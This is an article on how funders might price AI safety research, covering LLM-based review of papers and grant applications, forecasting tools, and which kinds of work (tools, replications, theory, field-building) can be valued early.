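Automated evaluation would make small payments more practical. The Unjournal, which pays experts to review economics and policy research, estimates in *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* that two human evaluations of a paper cost about $1,700, including management and other expenses, and that language models might reduce this to about $400. It compared the experts' ratings of 55 papers with those of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. In these preliminary results, the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6, depending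 on what they were rating. The lower figure is similar to the level of agreement among the judges in the forecasting mini-grants.

The experts gave one paper on forest regrowth an overall rating at the 50th percentile, while the model rated it at the 87th. The model's review was scored as covering 88% of the experts' criticisms, but another language model did the scoring and made some mistakes. It counted a general doubt about whether the results would apply elsewhere as a 75% match for the experts' very important objection that the study had used information from the wrong period. Even a complete list of a paper's flaws wouldn't determine its price, because a judge also has to decide how much each flaw matters.

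Harms used Claude to check the first round of grant applications to the Corrigibility Research Fund. Using a draft of Harms's criteria, Claude rated 93 applications, one at a time, as very promising, promising or not promising. It agreed with Harms's first impression 73% of the time. Harms noted that rating every application "not promising" would have done better, since about three-quarters belonged in that category. Claude initially rejected roughly two-fifths of the applications that Harms liked.

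Claude was still useful as a second opinion, since Harms changed position to agree with it in 13% of all cases. But it gave too much weight to claims it could confirm by running an applicant's code, such as how many tests the software passed. Harms was not worried that applicants would lie about such things. Claude also kept supporting two academics whose applications cited Harms's work superficially and read as if an AI had written them. If researchers knew that a model would price their work, they would have good reason to add easily checked numbers and flattering citations.

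Manifund's automated evaluator, Manival, scores funding proposals from 0 to 10. One model searches the web for evidence on criteria such as the team's expertise, and another combines the findings into a score. Users can choose their own criteria or simulate a particular grantmaker. A $5,000 project and a $500,000 project can both earn an 8, so the score can't serve as a price. Manifund's *Announcing Manival* therefore considered using Alexander's past valuations to estimate what a whole project was worth. One user found that Manival had marked down an applicant for giving no information about the team, although the application contained plenty. A funder who relied on such a tool would need to let researchers see its reasons and correct its mistakes.

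In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, FutureSearch used its own AI tool to forecast whether outsiders would adopt the work of 18 AI safety projects. For Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI models, the test was whether at least two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document using its tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. The forecast probability was 21% if a donor gave nothing and 31% if the donor gave the full $1.96 million.

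Adoption is easier to check than a reduction in risk, but much of it happens in private. According to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, many such organizations already use Transluce's tools but are reluctant to publicly credit outside toolmakers. A funder who paid only for documented adoption would underpay for them. The forecasts also depend on how demanding each test is, so a project with a higher percentage isn't necessarily more valuable.

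Manifund has also tried to compare whole organizations. In *GiveWell for AI safety*, a writer spent about 20 hours trying to assess AI safety charities by cost-effectiveness, as GiveWell does for global health charities. The writer sorted organizations by approach and found six seeking donations for work on superintelligent AI, but was unsure how to rank them.

Manifund's bulletin and its other comparisons of funders mostly concern money. Its Trace database covers $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*, but does not measure what the research achieved. Manifund hopes to advise donors on which funds to support, and to do that it would have to value the work those funds have paid for.

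### Work that funders can price early

Delaney argues that prizes work best when a valid solution is easy to verify. Some kinds of safety work meet this condition much sooner than others.

| Kind of work | What a funder can check within about a year | What may take much longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Who uses them and how much time they save | Whether the users' research makes AI safer |
| Datasets | Their quality and which studies use them | Whether better scores mean safer models |
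| Replications | Whether the original result holds up | Whether it still holds for newer models |
| Audits | What the auditors tested and found | Whether they missed something serious |
| Theory | Whether the reasoning is correct | Whether it helps anyone build a safer system |
| Field-building | Attendance, views and new contacts | Whether people do useful work they would not have done otherwise |

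Funders can price tools and datasets early because these reduce the cost of research they already pay for. If a tool saves 30 researchers two weeks each, at $3,000 a week, it has saved $180,000. Using that figure as the price assumes that the researchers' work is worth what it costs, a judgment their funders made when they hired them. Savings would be a poor guide to the price of a benchmark that mainly helps companies build more capable AI.

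It can take time to work out what a tool is useful for. Neuronpedia received $2,500 through Manifund in 2023, when it was planning a game. It later became a set of interpretability tools, which Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic use. A price set before the change would have been based on the game. A funder can handle such cases by buying only the results so far and leaving the rest of the certificate with the team.

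A replication is worth most when other people are about to rely on the original result. If funders plan to spend $1 million extending a method and a replication shows that it doesn't work, they can save most of that money. They should pay the same for a careful replication that confirms the result, because otherwise researchers have a reason to look for failures. Similarly, they should pay auditors for how thoroughly they test a system, not for how many faults they report.

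Theory is much harder to price early. The founding work on corrigibility is more than a decade old, yet Harms thinks the field is still immature and finds that even members of a hand-picked research group seem confused about the basics. A funder can check a proof soon after publication and pay for the effort, but any larger payment should wait until other researchers have built on the proof.

Field-building projects produce plenty of early numbers, but these don't measure the results funders want. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Sempere found that the nine videos from the next two years averaged 107,000 views each, up from about 20,000 before the grant, and rated the project more successful than expected, but could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A funder could wait a few years, ask people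 entering the field what had brought them there, and pay Miles a share of the price at that point.
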